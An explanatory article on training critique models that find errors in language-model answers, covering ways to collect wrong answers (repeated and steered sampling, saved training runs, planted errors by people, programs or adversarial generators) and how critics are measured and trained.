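# Critique models as generative verifiers: building their training data and training them

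## What a critique model is and what it learns from

A critique model is a language model that reads a question and an answer to it, and writes down what is wrong with the answer. It usually ends with a verdict, meaning a statement of whether the answer is correct. The answer normally comes from another language model, which researchers call the policy or the actor, and they often shorten "critique model" to "critic". (Reinforcement learning has an older use of "critic" for a value network, which predicts future reward as a number. A critique model is a different thing and writes text.)

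The policy and the critic work in a loop. The policy answers a question, and the critic writes a critique of the answer. The policy then reads the question, its first answer and the critique, and writes a revision. The critic can critique the revision in turn, and so on. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeat the loop until the critic's verdict is "correct", so a wrong verdict either stops the loop on an incorrect answer or sends a correct answer back for revision.

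*Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on machine-checked proofs for research, reports that mathematical agents increasingly run on loops like this, repeatedly writing, critiquing and revising proofs. One such agent, Aletheia, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. It solved 6 of the 10 research problems in the FirstProof benchmark, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Any capable model can act as a critic when prompted, and most systems reuse the policy as the critic. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that dedicated critics consistently do better than reused policies, which is the reason to train one.

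### Scores, judgements and critiques

Critique models are a type of verifier, a model that checks answers. The standard verifier is a language model fine-tuned as a classifier on right and wrong solutions. It outputs only a number between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. A generative verifier checks solutions by writing text.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, which costs $10, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. He saves $34. A candidate solution priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16, as if the two services normally cost $10 together, and concluded that he saves $42. A score-only verifier gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier checked it step by step, recomputed the price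 of the bundle and answered "No". Its score, the average probability of "Yes" over repeated checks, was 0.0015. This hand-picked example shows little more than how the method works, but the generative verifier also did better than the score-only one on the whole test set, where using it to pick the best of many candidate solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

Zhang and colleagues generated text in order to get a better score. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts generative verifiers into critique models and LLM judges. A judge picks the better of two answers, grades an answer from 1 to 5, or labels it right or wrong. Developers train judges on records of which answers people or strong models preferred. A judge may explain its grade, but nobody has to act on the explanation, whereas a critique is written for a reader who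 will act on it.

A judge can be good at ranking answers without being good at writing critiques that help improve them. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten judge models, six of which could write critiques for a policy to revise from. The policy revised one answer nine times, and the judge then picked the best of the ten versions. This pick was compared with the policy's single greedy answer (always taking the likeliest next token) and with the judge's pick from ten answers written independently. The score came from the less favorable of the two comparisons, with 1 meaning breaking even. All six judges scored below 1, from 0.941 to 0.996. The largest of them, SFR-Judge 70B, was among the best at picking from ten independent answers but scored only 0.951 with its critiques. Newer judges may well do better.

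### A training record

A critic learns from records of answers and their faults. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, collected 76,321 critiques of mathematical answers with a pipeline they call AutoMathCritique. One of their examples, slightly shortened, looks like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
| --- | --- |
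| Question | How many positive integers x make x² + 4x + 4 less than 20? |
| Wrong answer | Step 1: x² + 4x + 4 < 20. Step 2: this factors as (x + 2)² < 16. Last step: 5 positive integers satisfy the inequality. The answer is 5. |
| Critique | Step 1: correct. Step 2: wrong. The left side factors correctly, but the inequality should be (x + 2)² < 20. Final answer: wrong, the correct count is 2. |
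| Correction | (x + 2)² < 20 holds for x = 1 and x = 2. The answer is 2. |

The correction is right: x = 1 gives 9, x = 2 gives 16, and x = 3 already gives 25.

Such a record can train both models. The critic gets the question and the wrong answer as input and learns to write the critique. The policy gets the critique as well and learns to write the correction. Xi and colleagues trained their policy on about 8,000 corrections, since even good critiques would look useless if the policy ignored them. The collection also needs right answers paired with approving critiques, or the critic would learn to call every answer wrong.

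The slip in step 2 of this record doesn't explain the answer 5, because (x + 2)² < 16 leaves only x = 1, a count of 1. A later step must contain another mistake, which the critique doesn't mention because critiques in AutoMathCritique are meant to identify only the first error. The critique also states the correct count. A policy could copy the 2 without fixing its reasoning, in which case the successful revision would be weak evidence that the critique explained anything. Xie and colleagues instruct their critic not to provide direct solutions.

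### Discrimination, helpfulness and how to measure them

The critique in the table marks the answer as wrong and points to the repair. A critic's discrimination is how accurately its verdicts separate correct from incorrect answers, and its helpfulness is how far its critiques enable the policy to repair an incorrect one. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which trains critics for web-page code, also distinguishes diagnosing the current page correctly from improving the next version.

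A critic can be good at discrimination or helpfulness without being good at both. "This is wrong" is a correct verdict on a wrong answer, but it hardly helps anyone fix the answer. *SWE-Critix* (2026) evaluates discrimination in a verifier for coding agents and leaves the repair of failed attempts to future work. Helpfulness is harder to assess because it depends on the reader. A hint that is enough for a strong policy may not help a weak one, so *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) judges a critique by what one specific actor does with it.

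Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, use a set of measures that covers both abilities:

- Accuracy after revision is the share of revisions that are correct.
- The repair rate is the share of all answers that a revision turns from wrong to right.
- The damage rate is the share of all answers that a revision turns from right to wrong.
- Verdict accuracy is the share of first answers on which the critic's verdict agrees with the truth.

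Accuracy after revision equals the first accuracy plus the repair rate minus the damage rate. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, the policy solved 7.88% of a set of competitive programming problems at the first attempt. With the critic they trained, revisions repaired 4.73% and damaged 0.85%, which gives 11.76%. When the untrained policy criticised itself, it repaired 2.30% and damaged 1.82%, and ended at 8.36%. So self-critique made about half as many repairs as the trained critic, and then lost most of the gain by breaking answers that had been right. (Xie and colleagues describe these rates as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right solutions. The figures only add up as shares of all answers.)

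Verdict accuracy can also be misleading. On those same problems, a critic that called every first answer wrong would be right 92% of the time but useless. It's safer to measure accuracy separately on right and wrong answers.

When answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, grades can be used to count changes in the same way. *CriticGen* (2026) compares each revision with the original under a rubric and finds that 73.17% improved, 20.11% were unchanged and 6.72% got worse. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a weaker model in the same comparison, made 27.42% worse.

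### Why a critic needs both abilities

Xie and colleagues model the loop as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. An answer is either right or wrong. At each revision, a share *k* of the right answers stays right and a share *r* of the wrong answers becomes right. If *a* is the accuracy before a revision, the accuracy after it is

*k* × *a* + *r* × (1 − *a*)

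and repeated revision takes it towards *r* / (1 − *k* + *r*), wherever it started.

The calculation starts from a policy that gets 10% of its first answers correct. The strong critic keeps 90% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones, so 36% of answers are correct after the first revision (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36). The weak critic keeps 70% of right answers and repairs 15% of wrong ones.

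| Accuracy | Strong critic | Weak critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 10% | 10% |
| After one revision | 36% | 20.5% |
| After two | 51.6% | 26.3% |
| After three | 61.0% | 29.5% |
| In the long run | 75% | 33% |

The strong critic is better at both repairing wrong answers and keeping right ones, so mixing the settings helps separate the two effects. A critic that repairs 30% of wrong answers but keeps only 70% of right ones reaches 34% accuracy after one revision and 50% in the long run. One that repairs 15% and keeps 90% reaches only 22.5% after one revision, but 60% in the long run. Repairs matter more at first, when nearly all the answers are wrong. As right answers accumulate, keeping them matters more, and that depends heavily on discrimination.

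The same formula implies that revision can make a good policy worse. If a policy is right 90% of the time, one revision with the strong critic lowers its accuracy to 84%. A similar drop occurred in the Critique-RL experiments, where Xi and colleagues paired a small policy with a critic they had only fine-tuned on example critiques. The policy scored 50.00% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The critic's verdicts were right 62% of the time, and accuracy after revision fell to 46.46%.

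Xie and colleagues also simulated a final step in which a verifier picks one answer from all the attempts. In this simulation, strong critiquing with weak discrimination could beat stronger discrimination with no critiquing. I put limited weight on this result because the simulation sets the two abilities independently, while a real critic that can't recognise a right answer will tend to turn it into a wrong one.

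The fixed rates are also a simplification. In the programming experiment above, the trained critic's first round amounts to keeping 89% of right answers and repairing 5% of wrong ones. At those rates, the chain predicts about 17.8% after three revisions, but Xie and colleagues measured 15.15%. The answers still wrong after one revision are probably the harder ones.

### How a critic learns

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the critic a question and an answer and trains it to reproduce an example critique token by token. This teaches the format quickly and passes on whatever skill the examples contain. But SFT rewards the critic only for matching the examples, without checking whether its own critiques would lead to a corrected answer. The verdict is also only one word in a long critique, so it is a small part of the text the critic learns to reproduce.

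In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model, which predicts which critiques people would prefer. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic for code, this way. The score can also come from a checkable outcome, such as a correct verdict or, in the method of Xie and colleagues, a revision that passes its tests. Two algorithms are common. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits the size of each update and normally uses a value network to estimate how much reward to expect. Instead of using a value network, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several critiques of the same answer and compares each score with the group's average.

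Most of these tasks already appear in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI study that used SFT alone. Saunders and colleagues used examples from human labelers to train one model to write summaries, say whether a summary had flaws, critique it, rate critiques and revise summaries. They wanted to help people evaluate work that is hard to check, and labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When a writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, labelers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. The study counted a critique as helpful if a person judged it valid and useful, but it also tested whether critiques led to better revisions. Revising from a critique seemed to beat revising without one only when the model first selected the best of several critiques. The models were also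 worse at pointing out flaws than at telling that an answer was flawed, with no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap.

Developers still build critics in roughly the order Saunders and colleagues used, though models now do much of the writing that labelers did. Developers first collect wrong answers, either by sampling them from a policy or by inserting errors into correct answers. A person or a stronger model then writes critiques and corrections, often using a reference answer that the finished critic won't have. Next, developers filter out bad critiques, such as those that rarely lead the policy to a correct answer, and set the balance of right and wrong answers in the remaining data. SFT on this data produces a first critic, which some developers train further with reinforcement learning. The resulting critic then has to be tested on new answers, both for the accuracy of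 its verdicts and for the quality of the policy's revisions.

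## Sampling wrong answers from a model

A natural error is a mistake that a policy makes unprompted. To collect natural errors, developers give a policy questions that come with a reference answer or a set of tests, sample its answers and keep the ones that fail the check. These errors are sure to be ones that some model really makes, but they are harder to control than planted errors, which someone puts into an answer on purpose. Developers don't choose the mistake, and at first they don't know where in the answer it is.

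### Telling which answers are wrong

For mathematics, a program usually extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. A crude program will reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such failures. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of right answers. One audit in the survey found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

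A right answer labeled "wrong" does more harm than a missing example. Whoever writes the critique has to explain an error that doesn't exist, and the critic learns to find fault with correct work. As the policy improves, these mislabeled answers make up a larger share of the answers labeled wrong. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of right ones. If the policy is right half the time, the checker rejects 55 of every 100 answers, and 5 of those (9%) are right. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the checker rejects 19, and 9 of those (47%) are right.

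A second check on the rejected answers helps remove right ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) compared answers with Math-Verify, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and added a language model grader to recover right answers the program had missed. Language models tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. In one test in the survey, a model-based verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, and if its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, a second check would cut the share of right answers among the rejected ones in the last example from 47% to about 18%. It would also discard about a third of the wrong answers, which is acceptable when more samples are easy to generate.

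Unit tests for code typically err by letting wrong programs through. Xie and colleagues count a program as right only if it passes every test. They began with 26,443 competitive programming problems and kept 18,820 after removing duplicates, problems with malformed tests and 47 problems that overlapped with their benchmarks. Even well-formed tests can miss bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Longer test sets can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a longer set of tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Programs that fail sound tests are therefore fairly safe to use as wrong answers, but passing programs need more care because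 some are wrong and will get approving critiques.

Neither check covers the reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and a program that matches final answers will accept it. Whether this counts as an error depends on the critic's purpose. Xi and colleagues, whose AutoMathCritique pipeline supplied the record in the previous section, asked GPT-4o to check every step of the answers with a correct result. They kept an answer only if GPT-4o approved all of its steps, because they couldn't tell whether an objection meant that the reasoning was faulty or that GPT-4o was mistaken. This keeps the approving critiques fairly accurate, but the training data then has no critiques that identify faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, which is where a critic could add most to a simple answer check.

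### Repeated sampling

AutoMathCritique's first strategy is to sample answers to a question until some are wrong. Xi and colleagues mainly used Llama3-8B on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Sampling one answer per question would have produced few errors, because the model answered most of these questions correctly.

If a policy answers a question correctly with probability *a*, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in *n* tries is

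1 − *a*ⁿ

A policy that is right 90% of the time gives at least one wrong answer in 16 tries with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81, and gives 1.6 wrong answers on average. For a policy that is right 99% of the time, the probability is only 0.15, and it would take 230 tries to have a 90% chance of at least one wrong answer.

These figures assume that all questions are equally hard. A policy could also average 90% by always answering four fifths of the questions correctly and the remaining fifth half the time. Sixteen tries per question would still give 1.6 wrong answers on average, but there would be about eight for each hard question and none for the rest. Without a limit on answers per question, a critic's training data can consist largely of answers to a few questions. Zhou and colleagues set such a limit when they built a test set for verifiers. They sampled 64 answers to each question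 from each model and kept eight, with four right and four wrong where possible.

Sampling until an answer fails also picks out the checker's mistakes. If a checker can't parse the reference answer to an easy question, it may reject all 16 correct answers, making the question look as if it produces many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures across eight answers to the same question, where 0 would mean that the failures were unrelated, though some of this correlation may reflect how hard the question is. When a strong policy keeps giving the same "wrong" answer, the reference is worth checking.

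A weak policy produces plenty of wrong answers, so the reason to sample it repeatedly is to get different ones. Xie and colleagues used a policy that solved under 8% of one set of contest problems at the first attempt. They sampled one answer per training problem for SFT. For reinforcement learning, they sampled four and trained the critic on all of them, about 75,000 problem-answer pairs, to reduce overfitting. With one answer per problem, a critic could learn to associate each problem with a particular criticism and make little use of the code. Four answers make this harder, unless all four contain the same bug. Xie and colleagues didn't report a comparison with one answer per problem, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

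### Steered sampling

Repeated sampling doesn't show where a wrong answer went wrong, so the critique writer has to find the mistake. AutoMathCritique's second strategy narrows down its location. The policy first produces a correct answer. The procedure then picks a step, keeps everything before it, and has the policy rewrite the rest with more randomness. If the new ending still reaches the correct result, the procedure picks another step and increases the randomness again. Once an ending fails, the mistake is probably at or after the chosen step. Xi and colleagues give this position to the critique writer, and they keep the correct answers for critiques that judge an answer correct.

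The randomness comes from the temperature, *T*. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 3. The likelier token then has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−3/*T*)), which is 0.95 at temperature 1 and 0.82 at temperature 2. Over 20 such choices, the chance of taking the likelier token every time falls from 38% at temperature 1 to 2% at temperature 2. Some of the less likely tokens will only change the wording, but others will change a sign or drop a case.

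Real vocabularies are much larger, and a high temperature can turn an answer into gibberish. If one token's logit is 15 higher than those of 100,000 others, its probability is 0.97 at temperature 1 but only 0.02 at temperature 2, because the small probabilities of the other tokens add up. A critic learns little from spotting gibberish. Raising the temperature in small steps reduces the risk, as does sampling only from the few most likely tokens.

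Steered sampling can produce errors on questions that the policy almost always gets right, where repeated sampling finds none. These errors are less natural, since the policy would seldom make them at its usual temperature. The point where the temperature rises is also only a hint to the error's location, because the policy may make its mistake several steps later. The kept steps could contain a mistake too, since only the final result of the original answer was checked.

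### Saving answers from a training run

During reinforcement learning, a policy writes many answers and a checker grades each one. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reused these answers to train a critic, a method they call Mirror-Critique. They trained two solvers, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO on about 45,000 mathematics problems. With eight answers per problem, one pass through the problems produces about 360,000 answers that can be reused without extra sampling. Filtering left 170,000 training examples from the smaller solver and 116,000 from the larger one.

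The filtering included removing duplicates with Math-Verify. Since Math-Verify compares final answers, this step probably treated solutions with the same answer as duplicates even if their reasoning differed. It would also treat solutions with different mistakes as duplicates if they reached the same wrong answer. Correct solutions to a problem all share one answer, while wrong answers vary, so a filter like this mostly removes correct solutions. This may partly explain why about 75% of the answers were wrong in the unbalanced data that Yang and colleagues describe.

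Saved grades need checking before they are used as labels, because a reward can penalise things other than mistakes. In this run, the solver's reward counted any answer containing code as wrong, even if the result was correct, which makes sense for a solver meant to reason without code. But a developer who copied these grades unchecked would teach the critic that some correct answers are wrong.

The finished critic improved the choice between answers. With 16 answers per question from the smaller solver, a majority vote was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a vote weighted by the critic's verdicts. For the larger solver, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 63.0%. Those gains reflect the whole method, including how Yang and colleagues wrote the critiques and trained the critic. They didn't compare the saved answers with fresh ones from the finished solver, so the main argument for saving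 answers is that it takes less compute.

### Whose errors to collect

A saved training run mixes the errors of an early, weak solver with those of a later, stronger one, which are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. To make the comparison fair, they used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

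The judges in that experiment were prompted models with no special training, so it didn't test whether training on a strong model's errors makes a critic better at finding them. But the result is a reason to distrust a critic whose training and test errors all come from weak models, because such a critic could score well and still miss most of a strong policy's errors.

A policy's errors also change as it learns. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected an agent's failures on the same test tasks early, midway and late in its training. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and found that the most common causes changed. They then compared a critic that kept learning alongside the policy with one that stayed frozen. A 4-billion-parameter policy ended with lower scores in all four environments when the critic was frozen, by 8.3 points on average.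 (Li and colleagues report an average of 9.25, which doesn't match their four pairs of scores.) In a simulation of science experiments, the policy scored 68.58 with the frozen critic, 82.88 with the learning critic and 79.14 with no critic.

Outdated errors may explain that drop, but the frozen critic also apparently received no critic training, which could be the cause instead. The timing gives some further support to the first explanation. In an online shopping task, the policy with the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind later, as one would expect if the critic's advice was going out of date.

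*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* comes closer to directly testing which model's answers a critic should be trained on. It trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different actor, then used each critic to help improve Qwen3-8B at writing tasks. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with the smaller Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. The mismatched critics therefore produced 63% to 76% of the matched critic's gain. However, each actor both wrote the first answers and revised them, so the matched critic's advantage could come from familiarity with the actor's errors or from giving advice better suited to the actor's ability to revise.

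Xie and colleagues built their critic from Qwen2.5-Coder and trained it only on that model's answers, then also tested it on answers from the stronger GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one revision, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the critic before and after training. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems, and MBPP+ is MBPP with more tests.

| Policy | Problems | No critique | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
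| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeContests | 7.88 | 8.36 | 11.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.14 | 33.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.83 | 78.84 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.61 | 20.24 | 23.03 |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.32 | 35.36 | 33.39 |
| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 77.67 | 76.67 | 77.83 |

Training the critic on Qwen2.5-Coder's answers made it more useful to Qwen2.5-Coder on all three test sets. It also made the critic more useful to GPT-4o on two of them, but on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did about 2 points better with the untrained critic. A critic trained on one model's errors can therefore help a stronger model, but less reliably.

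Skill at detecting errors can also carry over to errors from other sources. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a coding agent to write tests that reject wrong repairs. The wrong repairs used in training were variants of the agent's own repairs with planted errors, along with its other failed attempts at the same problem. They then tested it on a fixed set of correct and wrong repairs, where the wrong ones had natural errors from several sources. The agent rejected 73.0% of the wrong repairs after SFT and 87.4% after reinforcement learning. It also accepted more of the correct repairs, so it hadn't simply become stricter. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent only for making correct repairs produced about a third of the gain, which suggests that most of the full gain came from practice at catching errors.

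None of these studies isolated the effect of which model the wrong answers came from. That would require training identical critics on different models' wrong answers to the same questions, then pairing every critic with the same reviser. *SWE-Critix* took all its training attempts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and lists other sources as future work. For now, the evidence modestly favors sampling mainly from the current version of the policy that the critic will serve, and sampling again whenever that policy changes much. Answers from other models are most useful for questions that the policy almost never gets wrong, and for a critic that has to serve several policies.

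## Planting errors on purpose

A developer who plants an error knows from the start where it is and what is wrong, whereas a natural error must first be found. The critique writer can use this knowledge, and a person or program can later check any critique by whether it mentions the planted error. Planting also produces wrong answers to questions that a strong policy almost never gets wrong.

Planted errors may differ from the errors that policies make on their own, and a critic trained on planted errors may become good at finding only that kind.

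### Asking a model to add a mistake

In AutoMathCritique's third strategy, Xi and colleagues have the policy solve a problem correctly and then prompt it to put a mistake into its solution. The prompt lists common reasoning errors and gives examples, each with a question, a correct solution, the step to change, the type of error and the resulting wrong solution. The policy then continues reasoning from the mistake to a final answer. If this doesn't produce a wrong solution, the procedure tries again, up to 16 times.

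A planted error is harder to spot when the later steps follow from it. If the model changed "6 × 7 = 42" to "6 × 7 = 48" and left the rest alone, the next line would still use 42, and a critic could find the error just by noticing the mismatch. If the later steps also use 48, the critic has to check the multiplication. Carrying the error through also makes the solution look more like one that a strong model got wrong on its own.

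When GPT-4o writes the critiques, it receives the planted mistake's exact location and a description of it, which is more than it gets for answers from steered sampling. Xi and colleagues also use attempts that reach the right answer as material for critiques that approve the attempt. Some of these attempts may still contain the mistake if the model later recovered from it, but GPT-4o's check of every step should remove most of them.

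Models don't always plant the error that the prompt asks for. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), a radiologist and a trainee checked 198 reports in which GPT-4 had been asked to plant one specific error. GPT-4 had confused left and right as requested in 63 of 66 reports (95%) and made the requested transcription error in 58 of 70 (83%). It made the requested negation error in only 63% of cases, and one group of errors about changes since an earlier scan in only 8 of 14. Newer models probably do better, but if nobody notices a failed attempt, the critic learns from a description of a mistake that isn't there.

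In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) first prompted language models to insert errors. The models often acknowledged the errors in the text or made implausible ones, so the researchers wrote a program to insert errors instead.

### Swapping numbers and names with a program

*Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (Xu, Zhang and Deng, 2025) uses a program to plant errors in fact-check explanations. The paper starts from published fact-checks, each with a false claim, some evidence and a short explanation of why the claim is false. In one example, the claim is that 122,000 people were sleeping rough. The evidence gives 122,494 as the number of homeless people and 7,636 as the number sleeping rough, and the explanation repeats 7,636. The program replaces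 7,636 with 122,494 and fills in the template critique "122,494 is not correct, the correct number is 7,636". It treats names the same way and makes up to 20 altered explanations per claim. Unaltered explanations all get the same approving critique.

The replacement always comes from the evidence. If the program made up a number, the critic could catch it by checking whether it appears in the evidence. Since 122,494 does appear there, the critic has to identify what the number refers to.

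Planting errors takes almost no resources per example, and the critics can be small. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, an older and much smaller language model. It produced feedback about five times as fast as a large model reviewing its own replies, and the revised replies were of comparable quality.

Swapping works only if the text contains something to swap. In a second dataset, on COVID-19 vaccines, the explanations for 307 false claims contained an average of 0.07 numbers each, or about 21 in total. A swap can also leave a sentence true. If the program replaces "the United States" with "America", for example, the critic learns from the template to reject a correct name. The program can make only the errors its rules describe. Xu and colleagues also wanted a critic for explanations that miss the point of the claim, and they had to use a language model, Google's Gemini, to write those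 bad examples.

### Paying people to hide bugs

For CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) calls this procedure tampering.

In the paper's example, a user wants a Python function, `n_lists`, that makes a list of *n* empty lists. ChatGPT's version returns `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates *n* separate empty lists. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`, which creates one empty list and refers to it *n* times. The two results look identical when printed, but in the tampered version, an item added to the first list appears in all of them. The contractor's description explains this, and people later use it as the reference for judging critiques.

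The contractors also had to check that the bug was hard to find. They ran an existing critic on the tampered code three times, and if it found the bug every time, they were supposed to introduce a trickier one. In the example, the critic's only criticism is that the function's name isn't very descriptive, so the bug qualifies.

If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* each time, and the three samples are independent, the bug passes this check with probability

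1 − *p*³

The rule removes trivial bugs but lets through many that the critic usually finds. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes the rule 87.5% of the time, one that it catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time, and one that it catches 99% of the time passes only 3% of the time. OpenAI didn't enforce the rule strictly, but McAleese and colleagues found that collecting bugs this way made them noticeably subtler. The team replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many against an early CriticGPT.

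Tampering could leave traces, such as a change in coding style, that a critic might learn to recognise instead of the bug. To test this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models did poorly, and performance improved gradually with model size, which suggests the tampering left no simple trace.

The planted bug may not be the only one in the code. The same example, as printed in the paper, has a second function that is meant to reverse a list but returns `input_list[:-1:]`, which drops the last item. This bug was there before the contractor edited the code. A critic that reported it would be right but would get no credit for finding the reference bug, so the contractors also rated whether a critique missed any other serious problem.

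Human tampering is slow and expensive. The paper's length statistics imply that several months of collection produced about 7,300 tampered examples and 5,700 unmodified ones. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to do the tampering instead, and expected the resulting errors to look more like the assistant's own.

### Training a model to plant errors

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "self-play critic", plants errors in solutions to mathematics problems. It trains two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. A "sneaky generator" turns a correct step of a solution into a wrong one, and a critic reads the solution up to that step and judges whether the step is correct.

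The generator first learns from natural errors. PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset, contains model-written solutions in which people labeled each step as right or wrong. It often has both a right and a wrong step following the same partial solution. Given such a pair, GPT-4 chose one of five error types (faulty logic, miscalculation, misreading the conditions, using a wrong rule, or taking a wrong approach) and then wrote out how to get from the right step to the wrong one. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 13,000 of these examples and the critic on 21,800 critiques.

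They then check, without asking a person, whether an altered step is really wrong. They have a solver finish the problem repeatedly from the original step and from the altered one, and keep the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. This test is strict, but it measures whether a step stops the solver from succeeding, not whether the step is wrong. It discards real mistakes that the solver notices and repairs, and it could accept a true but misleading step. Small samples also add noise. If the solver recovers from an altered step half the time, four attempts would still all fail 6% of the time.

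The critic receives the altered steps that pass this test, mixed with correct ones. The generator scores +1 if its step passes the test and the critic misses the error, and −1 otherwise. The critic scores +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Both models train on the results with reinforcement learning. The critic's reward depends only on its verdict, so it can score +1 with a bad explanation, even though there is a record of what the generator changed.

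The generator needs both parts of its reward. During training, the share of its altered steps that made the solver fail rose from 21.5% to 33.6%. When Chen and colleagues dropped the penalty for harmless changes, that share fell to 12.1%.

The generator and critic also have to be well matched. After one round, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of human-labeled solutions from 12 language models, rose from 70.8% to 76.8%. Chen and colleagues then paired the new generator with the new critic, which missed only 13.2% of the generator's wrong steps. Training on data from that pairing lowered the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. Training instead on data from pairing the new generator with the original critic, which missed 32.5% of the wrong steps, brought accuracy to 77.7%.

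*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar game with a verifier that outputs a score instead of a critique. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. A program decides whether the step is correct by comparing its numbers, terms and order of operations with a reference solution. This takes much less compute than SPC's repeated attempts, but the comparison can mark an unusual but valid step as wrong. The verifier also trains on steps from earlier versions of the generator so that it doesn't forget old errors.

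In one problem about rolling dice, Juneja and colleagues' generator first planted a miscount of the odd faces. Later it planted a misreading of the game's rules, and later still a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one. Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by the finished verifier scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest trained alternative, though a plain average of the scores they list gives a gain of 2.3 points. The verifier often failed to catch solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate. They suspect that the generator rarely planted such errors.

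A 2026 successor, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues), drops the separate critic and has one model both plant errors and recover from them. In this method, called GASP, the model solves a problem correctly, and the procedure cuts the solution off at some point. The model then acts as a "polluter", rewriting the next tenth or so of the solution to be misleading. It returns to its normal role and continues from the polluted text. It gets a reward in this role for reaching the right answer, and the polluter gets one when it doesn't.

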